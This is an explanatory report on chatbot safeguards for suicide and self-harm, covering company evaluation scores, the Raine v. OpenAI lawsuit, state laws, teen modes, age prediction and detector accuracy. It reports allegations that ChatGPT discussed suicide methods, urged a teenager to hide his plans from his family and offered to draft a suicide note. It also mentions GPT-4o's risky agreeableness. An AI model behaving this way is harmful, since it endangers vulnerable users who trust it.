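OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025. It estimated that, in conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model gave 65 percent fewer replies that fell short of OpenAI's policy than the August version of GPT-5 did. OpenAI did not publish the rate of such replies for either version, so outsiders cannot tell how many remained.

OpenAI published scores from a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, in which an automated grader rated 91 percent of the new model's replies compliant, up from 77 percent. OpenAI had picked the conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, so the error rate in ordinary use should be lower. ABC7 News misread the scores when it reported them as an admission that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9 percent of the time.

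Clinicians also found that the new model gave 52 percent fewer undesired answers than the older GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Across the mental health topics they rated, however, they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Random answers to a yes-or-no question would agree half the time. Because the clinicians disagreed this much about what a good reply is, a 91 percent score mostly measures how closely the model follows OpenAI's policy, and clinicians might dispute parts of that policy.

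Anthropic's results from December 2025 depend heavily on the type of test. The table gives the share of appropriate responses for two models that were new at the time and the older Opus 4.1. Anthropic has since released newer models.

| Test | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message with clear risk | 98.6% | 98.7% | 97.2% |
| Conversation of several turns | 86% | 78% | 56% |
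| Taking over a real conversation that an older model began | 91% | 73% | 36% |

In the last test, the researchers asked each model to continue a real conversation about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that a user had shared through the feedback button. A model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes an older model's mistakes harder to correct. Opus 4.1 did only slightly worse than its successors on single messages, so an operator that tested only those would have seen little reason to replace it.

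Anthropic ran all these tests without Claude's system prompt, so the scores reflect the model's trained tendencies. Claude.ai, with its prompt and banner, may do better. For a small operator that rents the model, these scores are more useful than scores for Claude.ai would be.

### The moderation record in Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, over the suicide of their son Adam, who was 16 and had used ChatGPT for about seven months. Their *First Amended Complaint* (Edelson, Wade-Scott, Scharg and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of what OpenAI's detectors recorded about him. These are the family's allegations, not court findings.

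The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image Adam sent. They say it flagged 377 messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50 percent and 23 above 90 percent. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, the month he died. According to the complaint, ChatGPT's memory recorded his age and that he had called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline". The family alleges that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with him, although ChatGPT routinely refused requests for copyrighted text.

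If these figures are right, the detector worked well enough to reveal a crisis. It would have raised 181 alarms at a threshold of 0.5 and still 23 at a threshold of 0.9. The family describes a system with no effective step after detection. OpenAI announced its alerts to parents a week after the family sued, and its safety summaries came the following year.

On the night Adam died, he uploaded a photograph of a noose, and the complaint alleges that the moderation system gave it a self-harm score of 0 percent. A system that judges each item separately can make this error even when the user is in crisis. A system that counted his alarms per week would already have been at its highest alert level.

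The record is limited evidence for setting thresholds because it covers one user, and his parents' lawyers selected the figures knowing the outcome. An engineer choosing a threshold would also need to know how many other users with 20 flagged messages in a week were songwriters, worried friends, or people who talked about suicidal thoughts for months and never acted on them. OpenAI has that data but hasn't published it.

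In its court filing, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but argued that a full reading of the chats shows that ChatGPT did not cause it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said Adam had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had described reaching out to people who ignored him, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI told PolitiFact that the family had quoted selectively from the chats and that it had given the court full transcripts under seal. A lawyer for the Raines called it disingenuous for the company to shift liability.

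Both accounts of the safeguards could be true, since ChatGPT may have referred Adam to help more than 100 times without taking any other safety measure. If so, it repeatedly did what SB 243's referral clause requires, and the referrals were not enough. This is a good argument for Oregon's rule that a chatbot must do more when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts.

The Raines also blame changes to OpenAI's written policy. They allege that OpenAI originally had ChatGPT refuse to discuss self-harm, then in May 2024 instructed it to give users "a space" to feel heard and not to quit the conversation. They see the new instruction as a way to keep people engaged. But Anthropic's protocol also has Claude remain supportive, citing crisis intervention practice, so staying in the conversation is weak evidence of a bad motive.

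The family's more damaging allegations are that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods in detail, urged Adam to keep his plans from his family and offered to draft a suicide note. Neither side describes a version of the policy that would permit these responses. SB 243's protocol has to prevent this kind of output, which a referral alone does not do.

The Raine case is now one of many against OpenAI. In February 2026, OpenAI reported in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that a court had coordinated several mental health cases about ChatGPT into a single California proceeding. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate suits on October 14, 2026, and that four more individuals sued the same day. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe. A company's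 published safety documents may become evidence in such cases, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the documents vague.

### Protocols written for SB 243

The protocols operators have posted are vague. Anthropic's is a few pages long and describes its training, detection system and banner. Under the heading "Evidence-based Methods", it lists in-house expertise, outside consultation, established frameworks and good industry practice. It contains no threshold, error rate or description of how suicidal ideation was measured.

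Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025), for the chatbot Pi, cites California's companion chatbot law as the reason it was written. Pi refers users to local crisis services, interrupts conversations that could encourage self-harm and may pause the chat so the user takes a break. The company runs its own safety benchmarks but does not report the results.

Both documents probably meet SB 243's publication requirement, because the law requires operators to publish only details of the protocol. An earlier version of the bill would have required regular outside audits and a public summary of the findings, according to an analysis by the California Assembly's privacy committee. The final law requires neither. The posted protocols describe the safeguards operators claim to have but don't report how often those safeguards fail.

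### Complaints about rerouting and referrals

Some users dislike being switched to another model. Turley issued his statement in September 2025 after what he called "strong reactions" about GPT-4o from users who had chosen one model and found that another answered when the conversation turned emotional. ChatGPT would tell them which model was active if they asked, but this is weak disclosure because a user has to suspect a switch before asking. A short notice at each switch would be more honest, though it might make a distressed person feel that they had been flagged.

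OpenAI has not published how many people complained or whether rerouted users were better off. Complaints alone can't show whether rerouting helped, since some users may have valued GPT-4o for the agreeableness that made it risky. But an adult who wants to talk about grief with a model of their choice can fairly object to a detector that wrongly flags sadness as danger. Safety also suffers if people learn which words trigger rerouting and stop using them.

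Complaints about referrals are less well documented. Saltz and Leibowicz quote researchers who say a hard stop with a hotline number may be a missed opportunity.

### Whether the statutes caused the changes

The dates help to separate the effect of the laws from that of lawsuits, press coverage and companies' own plans.

| Date | Company action | Law or lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | OpenAI begins training models to withhold self-harm instructions | |
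| First half of 2025 | | New York passes its first law; SB 243 is pending |
| Early August 2025 | OpenAI adds break reminders and plans better distress detection | |
| August 26, 2025 | OpenAI describes its safeguards and their failures | The Raines sue |
| September 2, 2025 | OpenAI announces routing and alerts to parents | |
| October 3, 2025 | OpenAI updates its default model | |
| October 13, 2025 | | California's governor signs SB 243 |
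| November 5, 2025 | | New York's first law takes effect |
| December 2025 | Anthropic describes its safeguards; Inflection AI posts its protocol | |
| January 1, 2026 | | SB 243's core duties begin |
| April 2026 | Google redesigns Gemini's crisis panel | A family had sued Google a month earlier |
| May 2026 | OpenAI adds Trusted Contact and describes safety summaries | |

OpenAI made its main engineering changes before either law was in force. It deployed the retrained model ten days before SB 243 became law, as its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) confirms, and clinicians had been working on it for months. OpenAI had also announced in early August, before the Raines sued, that it was developing tools to detect distress.

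The lawsuit probably sped up OpenAI's response. In its August 26 post, OpenAI said it had planned to write after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" weighed on it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* noted that the post appeared on the day of the suit. A week later, OpenAI set out a 120-day plan and insisted that the work was already under way. That may well be true, but the lawsuit could still have led OpenAI to release the features sooner. Google's update also followed a wrongful death suit, but Google may have started work before the suit, since a month is a short time to design a panel with clinicians.

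The statutes could still have had an effect before they applied. SB 243 already required a crisis protocol and its publication when the California Senate's judiciary committee analyzed the bill, months before Adam Raine's parents sued. OpenAI could see that a duty was likely and may have designed its crisis response to meet it. The dates can't rule this out, but internal emails disclosed in the litigation might.

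The clearest effect of SB 243 so far is in company documents that cite the law, such as Inflection AI's. Companies have also influenced legislation. O'Leary wrote that SB 1119 builds on youth safety measures that OpenAI had supported through its products and other channels, and the company urged the governor to sign it. Such a law partly codifies what a large developer already does, but it may matter far more to a small companion app that never had a crisis team.

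Duties that go beyond common practice will better test whether the statutes cause product changes. Two such duties, Oregon's rule on further intervention and Washington's on eating disorders, start on January 1, 2027. If operators add the required features for the first time around that date, the statutes will be the most likely reason.

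## Company documents on models and settings for teenagers

OpenAI serves teenagers and adults with the same models but changes their behavior when it thinks a user is under 18. It launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026, as a mode of the ordinary product. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), an account enters this mode automatically if the user gives an age from 13 to 17 or if the company's software estimates that the user is a minor.

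### One model, two sets of replies

A developer can train a single model, with the same weights for every user, to reply differently to adults and teenagers by adding a label for the user's age group to the model's input. Suppose a user asks the chatbot to pretend to be their boyfriend and describe his day. In training, the developer presents this request many times, sometimes with an adult label and sometimes with a teen label. A playful reply in character earns a high score with the adult label but a low score with the teen label, for which a friendly refusal that suggests another kind of story earns a high score. The reward changes from r(x, y), where x is the conversation and y is the reply, to r(x, y, a), where a is the age group.

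OpenAI appears to train its models in roughly this way. *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card (the safety report published with a new model), describes extra training data for teenagers that teaches the model not to engage in romantic role-play, encourage age-restricted challenges or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. For the next generation, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new under-18 safety training within post-training, which OpenAI credits with more consistent protection. Neither card explains how the model receives the age label. The simplest way would be a line in the system prompt.

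An operator has four other options, and it can combine them:

| Option | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Teen system prompt | Very little, even on a rented model | The user argues the model out of it, or it loses influence in a long chat |
| Post-training with an age label | Examples, graders and tests for both groups at every release | Teen habits leak into adult replies, or the reverse |
| Stricter detector thresholds for teens | Little engineering, but more false alarms | Blocks harmless messages, such as biology homework |
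| Separate teen model | A second model to train, test, host and update | Falls behind the main model |
| Closing a feature to minors | Lost users, and lost benefits for them | Teenagers lie about their age or move to a less careful app |

All five also fail when the operator gets the user's age wrong.

OpenAI's scores offer some evidence that training can keep a model's behavior with teenagers separate from its behavior with adults. On its adult test for sexual content, the share of acceptable replies fell from 97.0 percent for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant to 91.4 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol in August. On the teen test, it rose slightly, from 96.2 to 97.1 percent. The two tests apply different standards, so their levels aren't comparable, but a general loosening of the model would probably have lowered both scores.

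A separate model for teenagers would rule out leaks. However, it would probably be smaller or older, and a weaker model may be worse at noticing an indirect hint that something is wrong.

Small operators that can't retrain a model can add a detector. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), OpenAI released six teen policies written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, a free model that checks messages against a written policy. Operators can change a policy by editing its text, without retraining the model. The policies cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent role-play, and age-restricted goods.

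None of the six policies covers emotional dependence or secrecy, which are prominent in the new state laws. The nonprofit everyone.AI, which advised on the release, has written its own first policy on exclusivity and overreliance. OpenAI calls its set a starting point and acknowledges its internal policies go further, so a companion app that adopted only these six would still have a lot to build.

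### Closing the product

Character.AI, a companion app where users talk to invented characters, restricted teenagers the most. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25, with a shrinking daily time limit until then. They could still use other features, such as making stories and videos. Meta said in January 2026 that it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version, but it left its general assistant open to them.

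Anthropic doesn't allow anyone under 18 to use Claude. According to a copy of a Verge report on thevergetoday.pages.dev, Anthropic flags users who say in a chat that they are minors, and it was developing a system to detect subtler signs that a user is under 18 so that it could disable those accounts. Mistakes about age are therefore more serious for adults who use Claude, because they may lose their accounts, whereas adults whom ChatGPT takes for teenagers lose some features.

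### What a teenager gets instead

OpenAI's rules for teenagers are part of its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced under-18 principles with four commitments: put teen safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, encourage support from people offline, treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and be open about what to expect. As OpenAI says, these are statements of intent.

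The rules for teenagers change role-play the most. CDO Magazine reported that the models should avoid immersive romantic role-play with teenagers, as well as first-person sexual or violent role-play, even when it isn't graphic. A 15-year-old could presumably still get help with a short story about a battle, since the rule concerns scenes in which the chatbot plays a part. In August 2026 OpenAI extended the rules beyond role-play, so that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness.

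These rules are close to those in Adam's Law but looser than New York's, which seem to bar chatbots from playing any human character for a minor. OpenAI will probably have to tighten its teen mode there before January 1. It may also have to reconsider the personality settings. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky point out that teenagers can make ChatGPT more "friendly", "warm" and "enthusiastic". This may create an emotional bond whatever the model says about its own feelings. They are right that a rule about what the model claims doesn't cover its tone. New York's ban on flattery makes this a legal problem too, because an "enthusiastic" setting could easily produce excessive praise.

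The teen mode reduces content that promotes extreme beauty standards, unhealthy dieting or body shaming, as well as content about viral challenges that could push someone into risky behavior. The 2025 principles call for extra care when a teenager asks the chatbot to keep a secret about unsafe behavior. This is narrower and easier to apply than Washington's rule against encouraging minors to withhold information from trusted adults. For example, it covers a plan to meet a stranger but not a surprise party.

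ChatGPT for Teens is still allowed to discuss suicide, although the headline *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide* (Ortutay, 2026) suggests a ban. OpenAI's documents describe treating the subject with extra care and encouraging teenagers to turn to parents, teachers or counselors.

OpenAI published its first scores for this behavior in August 2026. They give the share of replies that met its teen standards:

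| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Sexual content | 96.2% | 97.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| Gore | 83.2% | 87.2% |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 72.5% | 86.5% |
| Eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% |

OpenAI again chose difficult cases, but the differences between categories are informative. A request for sexual role-play is usually obvious, while a request for a diet plan may come from a wrestler or from someone who is starving herself. The model still fell short in about one in five eating disorder cases, and Washington's duty on eating disorders starts in January.

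The card also claims that none of the differences from the GPT-5.5 versions were statistically significant. For the eating disorder scores, that would be true only if the test had fewer than about 50 independent conversations, so either the test was very small or the claim is wrong. GPT-6 Astra then did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, with the largest gains in the two weakest.

### How age prediction works

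OpenAI began rolling out age prediction across ChatGPT in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, the software uses how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. The help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics that the user talks about. The estimate can override the birth date that the user gave at sign-up. It can also change later, so ChatGPT may switch someone who has used the adult version for a year to the teen mode.

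All these signals are indirect. A user who asks about quadratic equations every weekday at 4 p.m. may be a student or a math tutor.

A system like this typically produces a probability p that the user is a minor, and the operator picks a threshold t above which it applies the teen mode. If M is the harm from treating a minor as an adult and A is the harm from treating an adult as a minor, the teen mode is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × A. The best threshold is therefore t = A / (A + M). An operator that considers the first mistake nine times as bad as the second should apply the teen mode to anyone with more than a 10 percent chance of being a minor.

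New accounts are a problem because they have no history. If a tenth of an operator's users are minors, a new user with no history has about a 0.1 probability of being one. If the threshold for teen mode is any lower than that, every such user starts in teen mode. OpenAI has a similar default, applying the under-18 experience when it isn't confident about someone's age or has incomplete information.

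OpenAI's help page says that age prediction "is not perfect" but gives no threshold or error rate. Torney and Radesky's list of what outsiders still didn't know in August includes the detection of teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that more than a few adult subscribers had ended up in the teen mode. Such complaints can't provide an error rate, and they reveal only adults mistaken for teenagers, because a teenager mistaken for an adult has no reason to complain.

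An adult can appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks ages:

1. When a new estimate moves an account into the teen mode, OpenAI sends an email and shows a prompt in ChatGPT.
2. The user gives Persona a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country.
3. Persona passes on a date of birth or an age estimate, not the images, and deletes them within seven days.
4. If the user is 18 or older, ChatGPT removes the teen protections and stops running age prediction on the account.

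Verification isn't available for every account, but adults moved out of the adult version by a new age estimate can use it at any time. It works only for adults willing to send a face scan or an ID to a company they may never have heard of. Those who aren't willing, some of whom have good reasons for privacy, will stay in the teen mode. A selfie check may also mistake a 19-year-old who looks 16 for a minor.

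### When the law presumes that users are minors

An operator that is free to choose its threshold can weigh both kinds of mistake. New York's new law presumes that users are minors, so it penalizes operators for treating a minor as an adult but not for treating an adult as a teenager. In the formula, this makes M very large compared with A and moves the threshold toward zero.

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, 100,000 of them minors. The error rates in this example are invented, but the pattern is typical of any imperfect detector:

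| | Moderate threshold | Very low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Minors in the teen mode | 90,000 | 99,000 |
| Minors in the adult version | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Adults in the teen mode | 45,000 | 270,000 |
| Adults as a share of the teen mode | 33% | 73% |

The lower threshold protects 9,000 more minors and restricts 225,000 more adults, or 25 adults for each extra minor. If the state doesn't accept behavioral estimates as proof of age, even more adults will be restricted, because every adult who hasn't verified their age will get the teen version.

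The harm from putting an adult in teen mode depends on the rule. Few adults will be worse off if a chatbot stops implying that it has feelings, and OpenAI already tells its models not to encourage dependent relationships with users of any age. But a romance novelist may lose a useful writing partner, and a 50-year-old man may get overly cautious answers about his diet. A teen mode full of adults could also become worse for teenagers, because the operator would have a commercial reason to loosen it. Better evidence of age would help more than adjusting the threshold. California's age signals from phones and app stores should reduce the guesswork, at least when the phone's owner gave a true age.

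OpenAI's *A European Youth Safety Blueprint for AI Chatbots* asks lawmakers to require "privacy-preserving age assurance" and under-18 safety policies. OpenAI already has both in some form.

### Settings for parents and limits on use

Parents who link their account to their teenager's can set quiet hours, manage some other settings and receive alerts in a few high-risk situations. OpenAI added alerts about eating disorders in August 2026. Parents can't read the teenager's conversations. Either the parent or the teenager can also set study hours, when ChatGPT by default uses questions to guide the student through a problem. Outside those hours, a reminder should appear when a student seems to be trying to avoid an assignment.

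These settings differ from the defaults in Adam's Law. ChatGPT encourages teenagers to take breaks, but OpenAI's launch announcement mentions no limit on session length or daily use. Since September 2025, a linked parent has been able to turn memory off, whereas the California law requires it to be off from the start for children, with looser rules at 16 and 17. Torney and Radesky say most families got little benefit from parental controls on social media, which they found confusing or never turned on. If the same is true of chatbots, a protective default will reach far more teenagers than a control that a parent has to find.

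### Does the teen mode hold?

The most detailed outside test comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media. Its testers sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, some before the teen mode launched and some after. The institute's October 2026 *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. The group had earlier rated ChatGPT "High Risk" overall, after OpenAI introduced parental controls in 2025.

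ChatGPT continued to refuse explicit sexual role-play, which is consistent with OpenAI's own high score for sexual content. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts with a linked parent, but no parent account received an alert. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old and told ChatGPT that she had cut herself and wanted to cut deeper. She continued for 15 minutes, and other chats lasted 30 minutes or an hour. Fowler also reports that the protections meant to stop ChatGPT from doing students' homework for them failed.

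Even if alerts worked only one time in five, there would be about a 1 in 18 chance of getting none across 13 accounts. This assumes that the accounts failed independently, but they may have shared a cause. According to a Korean news report, 송 (2026), *오픈AI 청소년용 챗GPT, 성적 역할극은 막았지만 부모 알림은 거의 울리지 않았다*, OpenAI objected that a link between a parent's and a teenager's account takes hours to become active. If the testers began soon after linking the accounts, they would have received no alerts even if the detector were perfect.

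The objection would explain the result but not fully excuse it. A parent who links accounts after a frightening evening needs the alerts that night, and should at least see a notice that they aren't working yet. Repeating the conversations on accounts linked a week earlier would show whether the delay or the detection caused the problem.

The institute also found that some protections got worse after the launch. That comparison can't isolate the effect of the teen mode, because OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model on August 6, less than two weeks before the mode appeared, and released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Running the same prompts on teen and adult accounts on the same day would separate the effect of the mode from that of the model changes.

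## Accuracy tests of suicide and self-harm detectors

A crisis protocol can only respond to the users whom its detector flags. Developers build detectors in several ways, and many products combine them.

The simplest detector is a list of keywords. It costs almost nothing to run, but it misses indirect messages and flags figures of speech such as "this commute makes me want to die". A fine-tuned classifier is a language model, often a small one, trained further on labeled examples. Guardrail models are classifiers that cover many kinds of harm, such as violence, hate speech and self-harm. Some, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, follow a written policy. A developer can also give a general language model the whole conversation with instructions for grading it. Such a judge model can usually make more use of context than a small classifier, but it is slower and costs more.

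*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the two models used by Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI. A fast model flags any message that might indicate suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and then a slower language model checks the flagged messages. If the second model confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources.

### What the scores measure

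Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true cases that a detector flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Positive predictive value, also called precision, is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. Many papers also report an F1 score, which combines sensitivity S and precision P as 2SP / (S + P) and is low if either is low.

A detector can score each message or a whole conversation, and error rates for the two are not directly comparable. In *MindGuard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) had psychologists play patients in long chats with a therapy chatbot. Three other psychologists then labeled 1,134 of the user messages, from 67 conversations. Only 3.7 percent of the messages showed a risk of self-harm or harm to others, but a quarter of the conversations contained at least one such message.

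The larger of the team's two MindGuard classifiers wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of safe messages at a threshold that caught 90 percent of the risky ones. The average conversation had 17 user messages. If errors were independent, a harmless conversation of that length would have a 41 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The real figure is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same conversations. Even so, an operator that acts on any single flagged message needs a much stricter threshold than one would choose from the message-level error rate alone.

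### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 weekly users and 0.15 percent of them (1,500 people) are at risk, in line with OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT. The table shows how a detector with 90 percent sensitivity would perform.

| | 99% specificity | 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| People at risk whom it misses | 150 | 150 |
| False alarms | 9,985 | about 1,000 |
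| Share of alarms that are true | 12% | 57% |

If p is the share of users at risk, the positive predictive value is sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)). When p is tiny, false alarms outnumber correct flags because almost all users are not at risk.

Many test sets hide this problem because half of their messages are true cases. On such a set, 99 percent of alarms from the weaker detector in the table would be correct, instead of 12 percent. *Text Psychometrics*, which used conversations from the volunteer service Crisis Text Line, handled this well by comparing methods on balanced sets and then testing separately with a realistic mix.

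Whether 12 percent is good enough depends on what the alarm triggers. For every person at risk who sees a hotline panel, about seven others see one they didn't need. That seems acceptable, since most people just glance at a needless panel, but less so if the alarm also ends the chat. SonderMind (2026), a mental health company that has released 300 test scenarios for tuning such detectors, warns against "door-slam" responses that interrupt harmless, helpful conversations.

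A call to a parent is much more serious. At 12 percent, for every family that got a justified warning, seven would get frightening news about a child who was not at risk. Some of those children would have told the chatbot something that wasn't safe to reveal at home. Even at 57 percent, more than two in five calls would be mistakes.

Adam's Law requires operators to act on credible and imminent threats to a child, which must be far rarer than suicidal thoughts. If such threats involved 50 of the million users, the better detector would catch 45 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only 4 percent of its alarms would be true. At ten minutes per case, checking them all would take four or five people a full working week. Most companies with a million users could afford that, but if an operator notified parents without this review, most of those parents would have children who faced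 no such threat.

A second model can do part of this work. Suppose it removes nine in ten of the weaker detector's false alarms and wrongly discards one in twenty true alarms. The share of alarms that are true rises from 12 to 56 percent, but the system misses nearly 70 more people at risk. An operator should probably accept the false alarms if the response is a hotline panel, but the second check is worth having if the response is a call to a parent.

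### Labels and disagreement among clinicians

To measure any of these rates, researchers need to know which messages are true cases. Clinical scales supply ready-made categories. The Columbia scale, which clinicians use in hospitals and drug trials, has five levels of suicidal thought, from a wish to be dead to a specific plan with the intent to carry it out. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* that some developers have built the scale into their classifiers. But an interviewer places someone on the scale by asking about intent and plans, and a single message to a chatbot rarely contains that information.

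Other developers write their own categories. MindGuard has three: safe, self-harm, and harm to others. *Between Help and Harm* uses six kinds of crisis, including anxiety and risky behavior. Flagging a message about a panic attack could therefore be correct in one test and a false alarm in another, so scores from different tests aren't directly comparable.

Clinicians also disagree. The three psychologists who labeled the MindGuard messages were unanimous on 94.4 percent of them, but nearly all the messages were safe, so random labels in the same proportions would have been unanimous 89 percent of the time. Researchers therefore report chance-corrected measures, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The psychologists scored only 0.57 on such a measure.

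In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) had two clinical psychology trainees rate 94 messages. The trainees chose the same severity level for 59 messages and disagreed about whether the chatbot should supply a crisis resource for about one in seven. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.51 on severity and 0.59 on crisis resources.

Disagreement like this limits how accurate any detector can appear, especially when true cases are rare. If 100,000 conversations included 150 true cases, and clinicians labeled those correctly but also marked 0.5 percent of the harmless conversations as risky, they would add about 500 false cases. A perfect detector would then flag only 150 of the roughly 650 labeled cases, and would seem to catch just 23 percent of them.

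An operator also has to decide how the detector handles uncertain cases. Lyu and colleagues built a system in which a language model answers 15 factual questions about an exchange, a text search supplies one more fact, and fixed rules turn the answers into a verdict. The system treats any uncertain crisis signal as present. Its false-alarm rate for crises was 48.1 percent, against 28.4 percent when the same language model was used as an ordinary judge. The clinicians chose to keep the cautious default after the team showed them its drawbacks. That may be reasonable for a panel, but the team had no evidence that the default caught any crisis that a less cautious rule would have missed.

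### Tests on users' messages

Nelson, Wong and colleagues tested a filter from the health technology company Verily, where most of them work, in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025). They compared it with general guardrails from OpenAI and NVIDIA on two sets of messages labeled by clinicians. The table also includes results for MindGuard, for Meta's guardrail Llama Guard 3 on the MindGuard messages, and for a judge model that Stamatis and colleagues used to audit Ash. The last column applies the formula above to a population in which 0.15 percent are true cases.

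| Detector | Test set | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alarms at 0.15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily filter | 1,800 simulated messages | 99.0% | 99.2% | 16% |
| OpenAI moderation | Same | 41.9% | 99.9% | 39% |
| NVIDIA guardrail | Same | 75.9% | 75.6% | 0.5% |
| Verily filter | 794 messages written by people | 98.2% | 85.9% | 1% |
| OpenAI moderation | Same | 88.2% | 89.9% | 1% |
| NVIDIA guardrail | Same | 90.7% | 88.6% | 1% |
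| MindGuard, larger version | 1,134 role-played messages | 90% | 96.9% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B version | Same | 90% | 93.4% | 2% |
| Ash audit's judge model | 600 real conversations | 100% (6 of 6) | 99.2% | 15% |

The Verily filter scored almost perfectly on simulated messages because the test was easy. The harmless messages were about subjects such as appointments, insurance and lab results, so few came from people who were miserable but safe. Ninety-one percent of the crisis messages stated the danger outright. The two clinicians who labeled the set agreed almost perfectly, which also suggests that few cases were hard. OpenAI's low sensitivity is partly an artifact of the test, which counted crises such as neglect and psychosis that OpenAI's categories didn't fully cover.

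The Verily filter's false-alarm rate rose from 0.8 to 14.1 percent on messages written by people. These messages came from a dataset about suicide and self-harm, so they were probably harder to classify than ordinary traffic. Most people ask a general assistant about things like code and recipes, which are easy to clear. If 95 percent of its traffic were that easy, with one false alarm per 10,000 messages, and the other 5 percent were as hard as this test, overall specificity would be about 99.3 percent. Specificity would be lower on a companion app, where people mostly talk about their feelings. An operator therefore can't rely on a vendor's specificity figure without testing the detector on its own traffic.

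The MindGuard figures are based on about 42 risky messages, only about half of which concerned self-harm. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 82 percent of safe messages at 90 percent sensitivity. The scoring method may partly explain this result. The researchers set the threshold using the probability that each model gave to the label "unsafe", but a reasoning model's answer is usually determined before it writes the label. Its scores then bunch near 0 and 1, which leaves few useful thresholds.

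The Ash audit is the most informative of these tests because it used real conversations. Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom work for Slingshot AI, sampled 20,000 conversations from late 2025, and their judge model flagged 800 of them. Ash's own detector had flagged 456 of those 800. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80. The detector therefore caught at most 85 percent of the real cases among the 800, a figure that assumes all 456 of its flags were correct.

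The detector may have done considerably worse. Clinicians also reviewed 600 of the conversations, chosen at random, and found six real cases. At that rate, the 20,000 conversations would contain about 200, and the detector would have missed 80 of them, or 40 percent. An estimate based on six cases could easily be off by a factor of two. Still, the detector clearly wasn't enough alone. In 77 of the 80 cases it missed, the chatbot's own reply gave crisis resources, which is a strong argument for training the model as well as adding a detector.

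The judge model flagged 11 of the 600 random conversations, including all six real cases, so 54.5 percent of its flags were correct. That is much higher than the 15 percent in the table only because real cases are more common among users of a mental health app.

### Indirect, coded, teenage and non-English messages

Many people don't state a suicidal thought directly. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) gives the example "The world would be better off without me" and proposes reporting how far a detector's scores differ between explicit and implicit messages. This is useful because an average over a mostly explicit test set can hide poor performance on implicit messages.

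Li and colleagues tested eight language models on 1,308 implicit expressions of suicidal thought and found that the models performed poorly at recognizing them. The researchers combined thinking patterns that psychologists associate with suicide, such as seeing everything as total failure, with events such as a factory closure, and had a language model write a text from each combination. Two annotators had to agree that each text showed suicidal thinking. Because every text counts as suicidal, the test can't measure false alarms. The texts can also resemble messages from people who are only sad, such as someone who writes about staring at a blank screen after losing a job, so a detector tuned to catch every such message would flag many of these people.

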